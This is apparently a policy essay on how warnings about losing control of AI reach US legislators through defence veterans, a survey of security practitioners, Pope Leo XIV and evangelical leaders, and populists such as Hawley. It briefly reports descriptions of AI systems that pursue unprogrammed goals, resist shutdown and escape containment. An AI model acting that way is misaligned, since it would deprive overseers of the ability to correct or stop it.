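Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official, has gone furthest. Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk on the website of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, described a system that pursues goals nobody programmed and resists shutdown. Once it escaped, he said, "no army can defeat it, no firewall can contain it". In June 2025 he took the warning to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, where, according to the newsletter Nimitz Tech, he said America was in a second race, against time, to control artificial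 superintelligence. Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* presents most of the hearing as talk about a future in which little changes, until Beall states the danger plainly at the end.

Beall's history partly supports both sides of the argument about EA ties. He recalls sitting in his Pentagon office in 2018, watching a televised speech by Xi Jinping, and noticing a book on machine learning on Xi's shelf. This fits his claim that Pentagon officials took AI seriously before effective altruists arrived. But he took the book as a sign that Beijing wanted to dominate AI, which is a different worry from losing control of it. By 2025 he was addressing AI safety researchers, calling FLI's president a friend and working for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. A legislator who knows this should consider him well informed but expect his views to be predictable.

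Jack Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general. He was the founding director of Project Maven, an early Pentagon effort to put AI to military use, and then the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to *AI, Trust, and the Future of Warfare* (2026), an interview from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank. By Calvert's reasoning, his caution about AI is informative because he spent years getting it into the armed forces. Marcus reprinted Shanahan's comment on Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. Shanahan was "skeptical" that AI was heading towards human extinction, but allowed that this might be a failure of his own imagination, and thought the book's proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration.

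Others come close to making the argument. In *We could win the AI war*, a commentary for Fox News, the conservative security analyst Maginnis (2026) described a threat that Americans were "building ourselves", though the loss he named in the title was of freedoms. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the Center for a New American Security republished, went further, arguing that nobody knows whether humans could control human-level AI or survive its arrival. In 2018, Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, wrote a report for the same think tank on how armed forces could lose control of technologies they were racing to adopt. He was concerned more with accidents and unforeseen interactions than with machines that had goals of their own. His report is some evidence for Beall's claim that defence specialists were working on the subject before safety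 groups approached them.

### A survey of 111 practitioners

Counting named speakers could miss officials who worry in private. The best evidence on them is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a confidential survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. IST invited 350 people through its professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered each $150. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 completed the questionnaire, 16 of them in an interview. Of these 111, 87% had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries and retired generals.

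| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AI match humans in all domains? | Median 2032; 80% expected it by 2035 |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; middle half 15% to 75%; 87% of respondents gave 10% or more |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills 10 million people before 2050? | 40% gave at least 5%; 26% gave at least 10% |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most gave less than 1% |
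| How much risk of catastrophe should society accept for the benefits of AI leadership? | 35% less than 1%; 26% at least 5%; 24% too uncertain to name a figure |
| What are the top three AI threats to US national security? | Misuse by adversaries 72%; automated disinformation 51%; weaknesses in AI systems' cybersecurity 39%; people gradually ceding agency to AI 39% |
| Should AI development favour speed or safety? | Balanced 38%; safety 32%; speed 29% |

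The respondents clearly did not equate losing control with catastrophe. A respondent near the middle on both questions would see a 33% chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years and a chance below 5% that it kills 10 million people by 2050. Even if every such catastrophe began with a loss of control, she must think that fewer than one loss of control in six would end that way. She may be imagining a system that acts on its own until people stop it. IST's wording leaves open whether that would count as a loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the scenario as AI operating "outside human control", which would include a temporary escape, but the press release, Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), adds "with no way to regain it", which would exclude one.

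IST gave most prominence to a different figure, that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. That figure covers only the 56 of 111 respondents who gave concrete answers to both of the relevant questions. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 in the same range and 22 in a lower one. The nine could have thought the risk was above or below their limit, because someone who estimated it at 2% and would accept 4% could choose the same range twice. The people who clearly thought the risk exceeded their limit were thus 45% of the 56 and 23% of the whole sample. Yet in the foreword Shanahan and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, wrote of "a majority of respondents", and IST left the number 56 out of its press release.

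The sample was also far from random. Some 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede that the sample probably overrepresents people who think the subject important. More respondents named technology policy as their expertise (55%) than defence and weapons (35%) or intelligence (16%). Among respondents, 87% put the chance of losing control at 10% or more. In the extreme case that none of the 239 people who did not complete the survey would have done so, the share among everyone invited would be 28%. The real share is probably well above that, but the calculation leaves out officials whom IST never approached.

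An opponent could easily tie the survey to FLI, which supported it. IST launched the wider project in partnership with FLI in October 2025, the month of the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Hamza Chaudhry, FLI's lead on AI and national security, gave a quotation for the press release and spoke at the launch. Shanahan and Reiner wrote that they were looking for a "Compton Constant" for AI, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, had already urged AI companies in 2025 to calculate a Compton constant, the probability of losing control of a superhuman system.

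Respondents, however, put misuse far ahead of ceding agency, mostly thought extinction very unlikely, and leaned towards speed nearly as often as towards safety, which is not what a funder would have wanted. FLI's support is a good reason to check how IST chose its respondents and worded its questions, but a weak reason to think that anyone altered the answers.

IST's own staff also stated the finding more strongly when they repeated it. The median probability was 33%, but the press release said that "33% expected that scenario to occur", which would mean that a third of respondents thought it would happen. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) records Tkeshelashvili saying at the launch that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although the typical answer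 was one chance in three. DiMolfetta's (2026) headline for the government technology site Nextgov/FCW, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, was more accurate. Cybersecurity Dive led with slow responses to AI threats and weak legal frameworks, and mentioned loss of control only in passing.

### The soldier's version of losing control

When the respondents did worry about control, they often meant something different from what safety groups mean. Asked about warfare, 62% put AI that speeds up decisions beyond human command among their top three concerns. A commander in that position has lost control because events move too fast for him, even if every machine does exactly what its makers intended. The remedies also differ. Respondents overwhelmingly wanted to keep people in charge of particular decisions, with 96% saying that only humans should decide to use nuclear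 weapons and 89% opposing letting AI autonomously control the systems that command nuclear forces.

The survey came closest to the safety groups' worry in an optional set of cybersecurity questions, which 42 people answered. None was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace, and 48% said it would depend entirely on how the system was built and deployed. They answered before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Tkeshelashvili said she was sure the summer's incidents would have influenced the results.

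The Institute for Security and Technology said in its press release that security professionals' strong private support for mandatory regulation "has not translated into broad public calls for the same". That finding rests on only the 42 respondents who answered about cyber risks, 93% of whom favoured some kind of regulatory standard. Still, many respondents were serving officials with careers to protect, so the small number of veterans who have publicly warned of losing control of AI may understate how many of their colleagues are uneasy.

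### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Many retired officers spoke out in March 2026, but on a different subject, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose, and when talks failed it moved to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a measure meant for firms that might be working for foreign adversaries.

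On 5 March, 35 people wrote to the leaders of the Senate and House Armed Services Committees to object. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (2026) contains the letter and all the signatories' names. They called the designation a dangerous precedent and urged Congress to write its own rules on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. They did not mention AI escaping human control. They did, however, warn that blacklisting Anthropic would weaken the country in "an AI race it cannot afford to lose".

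Eight of the 35 were retired generals or admirals, among them the former CIA director Michael Hayden, and three, including Danzig, had been secretaries of the Navy or the Air Force. With other former defence and security officials, including Reiner, the total was 16. The rest included the president of a teachers' union, a Harvard law professor and the head of an AI company. Fortune (2026) nevertheless reported a letter from "former defense and national security officials", and Washington Technology's *Private sector, former military leaders urge Congress intervene in Pentagon-Anthropic dispute* (2026) put "former military officers" first in its summary. Reporters evidently thought the officers were the newsworthy part of the list, and the officers' prominence makes them useful as a credibility substitute.

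Brad Carson, a former congressman and under secretary of the Army, signed as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group for AI rules. *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026) summarises a poll of 2,200 adults that the group released a week later. Three-quarters agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. Carson said that these principles should guide the rules for military AI. His argument was about who makes decisions in war. That differs from safety groups' worry about losing control of AI, because an autonomous weapon can make those decisions and still attack the targets its commanders intended. Shanahan objected to such weapons for another reason. He thought it ludicrous to consider any language model for them in its current form, because he judged the technology unfit.

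The officers who supported Anthropic in court said even less about AI risk. Twenty-two former high-ranking military officials backed one brief (Newsday, 2026). According to Lima-Strong and Hendrix's *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (2026), the officials argued that a military grounded in the rule of law grows weaker when the government acts without legal foundation, and that the supply chain risk designation could keep the best technology from the troops. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency and now sits on OpenAI's board, also defended Anthropic. "We need Anthropic. We need OpenAI," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* (2026). His support was surprising from a director of a rival company, but he was arguing for keeping AI companies close to the Pentagon, not warning about AI risk.

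Robert Dees, a retired Army major general, sided with the Pentagon on the main question in the same dispute. In *A retired general's warning*, Dees (2026) considers it scandalous that a private company could veto how the armed forces used AI. He also emphasizes "control", but he means the government's control over its suppliers. He wants Washington to develop open-source models that it and its closest allies can inspect, change and deploy without anyone's permission.

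### Two conclusions from one frame

All these speakers treat AI as a question of national security, which gives the loss-of-control argument standing but also carries a risk. The armed services committees are used to planning for disasters that may never happen, and they write an annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. In July 2026 the Senate committee approved language barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a rule that keeps people in control whatever one thinks of superintelligence.

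The risk is that defence committees usually think about dangers in terms of an enemy, while the original argument applies to whoever builds the system, Americans included. A listener who sees the danger as a matter of national rivalry may hear that AI is powerful enough to decide the contest with China and conclude that the United States must build it first. This way of thinking was well established in Congress before the new messengers arrived. *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, listed "maximizing AI development" for military strength among the topics of a 2023 meeting on AI and national security.

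Two officials can share this outlook and disagree about what to do because they estimate the risk of losing control differently. Suppose that racing gives the United States an 80% chance of building superintelligence before China, and that whoever builds it has a chance c of losing control. Slowing down cuts the American chance of being first to 60%, but halves the risk to c/2. Both officials rate superintelligence under American control at 100, under Chinese control at 25 and under nobody's control at 0. Racing is then worth (1 − c) × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 25), or 85(1 − c). Slowing down is worth (1 − c/2) × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 25), or 70(1 − c/2). Racing is better if c is below 30%, and slowing down is better if c is above 30%.

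The numbers are invented, but the disagreement they illustrate is real. In the IST survey, the middle half of the estimates of the chance of AI operating outside human control ran from 15% to 75%. The survey asked about a broader event than c, but if opinions on c are spread as widely, security professionals who agreed on everything else in the example would still disagree about whether to slow down. The choice also depends on how bad they think Chinese control would be. An official who thinks it as bad as no control at all should keep racing until c reaches 40%. If China slowed down too, the American chance of being first would stay at 80%, and slowing down would be better at any level of risk.

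Beall therefore wants a treaty with Beijing. In his 2025 talk he said that the race to human-level AI could not be won, "only survived", and that America would compete with China commercially and militarily but was "not suicidal". He also called for tighter export controls, much faster adoption of AI by the Pentagon and perhaps 20 more deals like the one to supply the United Arab Emirates. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reported that he favoured "smart guardrails" and blamed "regulatory overcorrection" for the country's lack of nuclear energy. A congressman interested in the race could quote Beall's testimony at length without mentioning the second race.

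At the hearing in June 2025, Beall sat beside Thomas Mahnken, a former deputy assistant secretary of defence. In *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), Mahnken told the members that competition with China would shape the global political order for decades. According to Nimitz Tech, he feared that the United States would fall behind if it held back its own innovation or let China steal its technology. Later witnesses before House committees made similar arguments. *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026), by a cybersecurity entrepreneur, begins its argument with "We are in a race". *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), testimony from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), was meant to dispel "myths" that were leading policymakers towards defeat. FDD also employs Mark Montgomery, one of the retired admirals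 who signed the letter for Anthropic.

Beall and Dees both start from China but reach opposite policies on open-source models. Beall wants a threshold above which companies may not publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because Chinese researchers have used American open-source AI for military purposes. Dees wants the government to invest in open-source models because Chinese ones can be adapted faster than anything the Pentagon rents. Neither man gives as a reason that nobody can recall or shut down every copy of a model once its weights are public, though this matters a great deal to people worried about loss of control.

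Safety groups have also made security arguments. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety published a strategy in which rival states would deter one another from seizing dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that tried. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund promoted it in *New proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation*, warning that superintelligence could "fundamentally alter global balances of power". A few months later, Beall expressed alarm at talk in war colleges and Silicon Valley of bombing data centres, which he called irresponsible. In the IST survey, 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 61% supported arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

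Serving officials have mostly favored racing to develop AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended, so the strategy accepts some of the danger that safety groups warn about in order to move faster. In September a senior Pentagon official publicly dismissed a warning from an Anthropic researcher (Claims Journal, *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning*, 2026), and other Pentagon officials attacked effective altruism by name.

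On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, former officials testified at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on the next generation of threats. According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), they told members that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. They had presumably prepared their testimony before the news came out.

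## Religious leaders

Pope Leo XIV, the first American pope, has made AI a main concern of his papacy. He told scientists at the Vatican on 30 October 2026 that people who see AI only as a race to win may forget those left behind. Most of the security veterans, by contrast, treat AI as a contest with China. Evangelical leaders have said less about AI than Leo has, but some have used wording closer to that of the safety groups.

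In Lupia's terms, believers will readily assume that a pope or a pastor shares their interests, but they have little reason to think he knows how AI systems work. A religious leader can speak with authority about what AI should be for, though he has to rely on others for the claim that people might be unable to control it.

### What the pope has warned about

Leo set out his views in *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. He signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII's encyclical on the rights of workers. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) summarises his fear that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel, which concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points. Much of his case rests on human dignity. *Report from the Vatican*, by the psychologist Marcus (2026), quotes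 a passage in which Leo writes that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love, work or friendship mean.

Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject twice in August. He told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new kind of domination and that AI threatened the family (Gioino 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). A week later he told a group of administrators that machines were making decisions about human life (Hale 2026, *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments*). In these speeches, the people who lose control are those subject to a decision, such as someone whom software has placed on a target list, and the software may be doing exactly what its owner wants.

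Whether Leo has warned about loss of control therefore depends on the definition. The Singapore Consensus includes people passively giving up control, which Leo has certainly warned about. Vatican News' *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (2026) describes a July message in which he said that "the loss of human agency in critical areas" had helped prompt the encyclical. Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame, similarly told Arc, a magazine on religion and politics, that AI was "very quickly displacing" human reason, freedom and judgment.

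The Vatican has said less about AI systems that escape their makers' control. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 under Pope Francis, mentions researchers who see an "existential risk" to humanity, but in a passage on autonomous weapons. Leo also spoke of weapons at the encyclical's launch, saying that "very troubling voices" had told him of weapons beyond effective human governance and that this had convinced him AI must be "disarmed" (OSV News, *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed*, 2026).

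Pope Leo's clearest statement came on 28 September, two weeks after President Trump had called the danger a hoax. On the flight home from France, a reporter asked him what the United States and China should do about catastrophic risks from AI. According to ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026), he answered that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, but that people should take the experts' concerns seriously. He also rejected the idea that anyone had invented those concerns for financial or other gain. This answered the kind of attack made with the effective altruist label. According to Nicastro's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (2026), the administration was then trying out the claim that effective altruism was the hidden source of all scepticism about AI.

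The remark probably did little to persuade Trump's supporters. Leo had already clashed with the president over the war in Iran and over migration, so by Calvert's reasoning they could learn little about AI from another disagreement. Leo was also passing on what specialists had said, so a legislator who has already counted Bengio's warning should not count the pope's as independent evidence that the danger is real.

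Paolo Benanti, the friar who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, has spent years on what he calls "algorethics", the attempt to build ethical limits into software. But Hardin did not quote him, so his reasons for signing are as unclear as Mullen's.

### Evangelicals and Southern Baptists

Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, wrote that people should not rush to build "machines and mechanisms we cannot control". Johnnie Moore gave a similar warning, which matters more in Republican Washington because he advised Trump's first White House on relations with evangelicals and has little obvious reason to embarrass the president.

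Moore had also made the point before FLI published its October statement. In May 2025 he and Samuel Rodriguez, who leads a large network of Hispanic evangelical churches, sent Trump an open letter that welcomed AI tools for curing diseases and opposed uncontrollable superhuman machines, in nearly the same words that Moore used in the October press release. So he did not take up the cause just to oblige the statement's organisers, though he may have got the argument from FLI, whose standard case also contrasts useful tools with uncontrollable machines.

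The policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in 2019, and the convention's annual meeting passed a resolution on AI in 2023. The resolution starts from the belief that God made human beings in his image. In it, Southern Baptists asked leaders in government and industry to develop and regulate the technology with great care, and warned of dehumanising results. Neither text is about people losing control of AI.

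| Speaker | What was said about control | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vatican note, January 2025 | Some researchers see an "existential risk" in AI weapons | Prohibit lethal autonomous weapons |
| Johnnie Moore, October 2025 | Nobody knows how to control smarter-than-human machines | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees |
| Walter Kim, October 2025 | Do not rush to build machines "we cannot control" | The same prohibition |
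| Leo XIV, May 2026 | Weapons may be beyond effective human governance | "Disarm" AI, regulate it and slow it down |
| Leo XIV, September 2026 | Fears of AI going rogue are not "fake news" | Talks between political and AI leaders |
| Leo XIV, October 2026 | The consequences of very powerful systems may be impossible to foresee or control | Ban lethal autonomous weapons; create international institutions with independent oversight |

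The two evangelicals who stated the danger most plainly endorsed the safety groups' remedy by signing a text that FLI had drafted. Leo chose his own remedies, none of which singles out superintelligence. A slowdown would suit someone worried about loss of control, but a ban on autonomous weapons would still let companies build a system that could escape from a data centre.

### How safety groups approached the churches

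In October 2024, two years before the October meeting, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, spoke at a forum at the Vatican. McLellan, reporting for Catholic readers, wrote that he urged the Church to call for a pause on human-level AI and superintelligence until someone worked out how to control them. He cited human cloning as a precedent. In the version Catholic News Service published, he said that companies could have made a great deal of money from cloning, but the Church opposed it and it was now illegal everywhere. That overstates the ban, since the United States has no federal law against cloning a human being.

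FLI has since set up a Traditional Religions on AI Futures Project. In June 2026, the project's team gathered religious leaders of several faiths, computer scientists and policy specialists in Washington to discuss the encyclical, which had appeared a month earlier. *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) describes the meeting. Vish and Khan work for the Institute for Security and Technology, whose survey of security practitioners FLI also supported.

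The meeting on 30 October was the closest contact so far. FLI organised it with the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics institute, according to the Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026). Tegmark and Stuart Russell spoke before the pope received the participants. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI* quotes Russell saying that AI developers admit there is "a good chance that every human being will die" if they succeed. Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, the academy's president, asked instead how to keep AI serving the human person and the common good.

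Leo's address was closer to Pegoraro's question than to Russell's warning. Most of it followed the encyclical he had signed five months earlier and cited its paragraphs, but the sentence about systems that people cannot foresee or control cites none. FLI may have prompted that sentence, although Leo could equally have taken the idea from the summer's news. His appeal on weapons came from a different campaign. The head of the United Nations and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for a treaty in August, and Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*, reports that Leo was addressing the governments due to meet in Geneva the next month.

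The Vatican's interest in AI did not begin with FLI, however. Church officials have met Silicon Valley executives for nearly a decade at the "Minerva Dialogues" (USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026)). The Pontifical Academy for Life launched its Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020, and in May 2026 Pegoraro said that current debates had strongly confirmed it (Rome Call for AI Ethics' *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026)). Microsoft and IBM were among the first signatories, and Jewish and Muslim representatives signed in 2023. The Call's six principles include transparency, inclusion and responsibility, but it does not address AI that escapes its makers' control.

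The companies have had at least as much access as the safety groups. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's launch, and in *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026) the pope thanked him for accepting the Vatican's invitation. Anthropic has links to effective altruist donors, but they are poor evidence that anyone recruited the pope, since the invitation came from the Vatican.

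### Miller at the National Conservatism conference

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who belongs to both effective altruism and Humans First, took the argument to religious conservatives himself at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025. The conference had about 1,200 registered attendees, including administration staff, and some sessions opened with prayers by priests, ministers and rabbis. Miller told the audience that superintelligence was a "false god" that would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He published the full text of the talk as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025).

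Miller began with the risk of extinction, which he put well above 50%. Because listeners often found that risk too speculative, he spent most of the talk on what would happen if superintelligence worked as the companies hoped. He said AI tutors would teach children the values of the San Francisco Bay Area, and machines would take every job, leaving families to live on welfare. He also predicted that AI partners would make human ones seem dull, and that engineers who had lost their faith would worship what they had built.

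His remedy did match the loss-of-control argument. He wanted a worldwide halt to superintelligence, enforced by treaty, and a campaign to brand its developers as evil. He answered the objection that China would build it first by saying that the machine would be the only winner, so both countries would gain by stopping.

In his talk, Miller introduced himself as a professor, a conservative, a patriot and a parent, and did not mention effective altruism. His list of people who had put their faith in superintelligence included "Rationalists", whose community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, and "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. In the discussion below the text, Kaj Sotala objected that a talk meant to build an alliance had attacked much of the AI safety community, and he expected it to make sympathetic listeners discount the people who had done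 most to understand the problem. Miller answered that moral stigma was the main tool available, and that technical safety work often served as cover for companies that kept building.

The disagreement matters because a messenger can avoid the label by helping to discredit the people it applies to. Miller reported that his talk drew good questions and follow-up from conservative media, including an interview for Bannon's *War Room*, but this was his own assessment. Church leaders also signed the Humans First letter of May 2026, which argued for government testing of AI models rather than the worldwide halt Miller wanted.

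### A second reason for the same policy

Religious objections to replacing human beings could support a ban on superintelligence even if the loss-of-control argument failed. Someone who thinks the harm to dignity, work and family would outweigh the benefits even if superintelligence stayed under control will oppose building it, however small the chance that it escapes. LeCun could persuade her that machines would not try to dominate people without changing her mind about the policy.

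By the same expression, the alliance would last only until somebody found a reliable way to control AI. Someone worried only about control sets H at zero and would allow superintelligence once c was low enough. The *Statement on Superintelligence* provides for lifting the prohibition on those terms, if the public agrees. The religious objector would still oppose superintelligence, and she has little reason to want research that lowers c, which may be why Miller was so dismissive of it.

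The leaders who have spoken most about AI don't object to the technology itself. Moore wants rapid progress on tools that cure diseases, and Leo wants the poor to share the benefits. Even Miller advises a company that uses AI to match couples who want marriage and children. A listener might still respond to "AI is dehumanising" by opposing chatbots in schools and doing nothing about the most powerful models.

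Some religious premises work against the safety case more directly. The Southern Baptists' 2019 statement says that Christians do not fear the future, because nothing people create can thwart God's plan or supplant humanity. A believer could conclude that AI cannot cause human extinction. But a believer could also hold, as Christians who campaign against nuclear weapons do, that trusting in God's plan does not excuse recklessness.

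Leo's insistence that machines are "tools, not persons" complicates the argument that humans could lose control of AI. That argument does not require a conscious machine, just as a chess program does not need feelings to beat its opponent. But people expect to be able to control a tool, and FLI uses "tool" for the controllable AI it would like companies to build instead of superintelligence. A congressman who hears that all AI is a tool may not see how it could escape human control.

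Leo and the safety groups can both oppose legal personhood for AI systems, but for different reasons. Leo opposes rights for AI systems because people harmed by one would have no human being to hold responsible. Someone worried about control could oppose such rights because a court might use them to stop a company from shutting down a system.

Tegmark's own precedent, human cloning, is less encouraging. In the early 2000s, nearly every government at the United Nations opposed cloning human beings, and France and Germany proposed a treaty against it. The Vatican, the United States and others wanted the treaty to also ban cloning embryos for research, because they objected to creating human embryos in order to destroy them. Governments that allowed such research refused. In 2005 the General Assembly gave up on a treaty and adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34.

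## Populists in Congress and in Trump's movement

Republican leaders want light regulation of AI because they think strict rules would let China overtake American companies. A minority of Republicans in Congress, and some of the best-known figures in President Trump's movement, say those companies already have too much power. These populists warn about AI and also make other demands, most of them older than any worry that AI could escape human control.

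### Grievances older than the AI debate

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, spent years attacking social media companies, partly over alleged censorship of conservatives, before he turned to AI. He sees the two fights as one. "It's all the same people," he said of Google, Microsoft and Meta at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in July 2023 (official transcript, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). He complained that the Senate had talked a lot about regulating those companies but had brought no meaningful bill to the floor, and he asked whether it would act this time.

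Hawley also told the magazine Compact in February 2026 that the gravest risk to working people was that AI would replace them. He considers this a political danger as well as an economic one, because he thinks a republic needs citizens who can support themselves. He therefore dislikes Silicon Valley's usual remedy, a universal basic income, which would pay people whether or not they worked.

Data centres have brought the quarrel over AI to towns that had no reason to follow it before. Hawley (2026), in *Hawley Op-Ed*, describes how hundreds of residents of Festus, a Missouri town of about 14,000, packed a school gymnasium to ask what a $6 billion data centre would do to their electricity bills and water. The council approved the project, and a few weeks later voters threw out every incumbent up for re-election. Megan Mullin, a political scientist at UCLA, told AFP in an article carried by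 the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard that such projects often go to rural places where people already feel ignored. Trump is strongest in rural areas, where he won 69% of the vote in 2024.

In 2025 Hawley invited the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, to testify before his subcommittee. The family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him and urged him not to confide in them. In April 2026 the Judiciary Committee voted 22–0 for Hawley's bill to punish companies whose chatbots solicit children sexually or coach them towards self-harm. When Hawley wrote about the bill in June, the full Senate had not voted on it.

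The last grievance, and the one that sounds most like the safety groups' argument, is against transhumanism, the idea of using technology to overcome sickness, ageing and death. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, attacked it on his *War Room* podcast in February 2021, calling it "a religion of the technocratic elite". The quote appears in *Steve Bannon's latest crackpot theory*, by Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media. Hawley made transhumanism the subject of his speech at the National Conservatism conference in September 2025, where Geoffrey Miller also spoke. "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist," Hawley said, according to *ICYMI* (2025), published by his Senate office. He predicted a caste system in which genetically modified people would rule everyone else. The pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please! took the speech as plain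 hostility to progress.

Opponents of transhumanism and people who fear losing control of AI disagree about who would cause the harm. Hawley blames an elite who use AI to rule over others. In the loss-of-control argument, even well-meaning engineers with no desire for power could cause the harm if they cannot reliably set a system's goals. If the only problem were the character of men like Elon Musk, better people could build superintelligence safely. Bannon has urged Trump to nationalise Musk's rocket company SpaceX, according to Salon (2025). Nationalising AI would not remove the risk of losing control, because a system could escape from a government laboratory as well as from a private one.

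### What Hawley has meant by control

Hawley's record on AI starts with a hearing on 16 May 2023, at which he questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI. His Senate staff put concerns about election integrity and company liability in the title of their summary, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023). In his opening remarks he wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press or like the atom bomb. Some safety advocates hoped this meant that he would accept that AI posed a risk of extinction if someone asked him. The comparison is thin evidence for that, since an atom bomb does terrible harm but goes off when people decide to use it.

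The hearing two months later is a better test, because Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were there to make the loss-of-control argument and two senators responded to the same written testimony. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chairman, spoke of a device "programmed to resist any turning off" and of countermeasures against systems that ran out of control. Hawley, who spoke next, asked people to imagine AI in the hands of two or three corporations that were "basically governments unto themselves", and called that "the true nightmare". The only document he submitted for the record was a newspaper article about how cleaning up ChatGPT's output had harmed workers. When he questioned the witnesses, he pressed Dario Amodei on what Google might do with Anthropic's technology, and concluded that control of AI by a handful of companies and governments was "a huge, huge problem".

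Hawley had therefore heard the argument from two of its best advocates by the summer of 2023, but he kept using the word "control" to mean something else. Loss of control in the safety groups' sense did not appear in one of his bills until 29 September 2025, when he and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would set up a testing programme for advanced AI at the Department of Energy. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) quotes a memo shared with reporters, which said the programme would collect data on "loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries". Hawley's announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), opened instead with national security, civil liberties and labour protections.

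The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Nate Soares is president, called the bill "a great first step" in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, but complained that companies would not have to disclose a model before training it or using it internally. The public record does not show whether safety groups suggested the passage on loss of control or whether it came from Blumenthal, who had talked about the subject since 2023. Either way, Hawley put his name to it three weeks before FLI published its *Statement on Superintelligence*.

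He gave it little emphasis afterwards. When Compact asked him in February 2026 for the greatest risks, he said that others in the room knew more about the technical ones. In June he published the article about Festus under the headline "AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It". Its section on safety was about chatbots and children, and he wrote there that the most dangerous frontier of AI was "your child's bedroom". He also called AI "a tool that can be used for good or for ill". His final fear, taken from C. S. Lewis, was that some men would use AI to conquer others.

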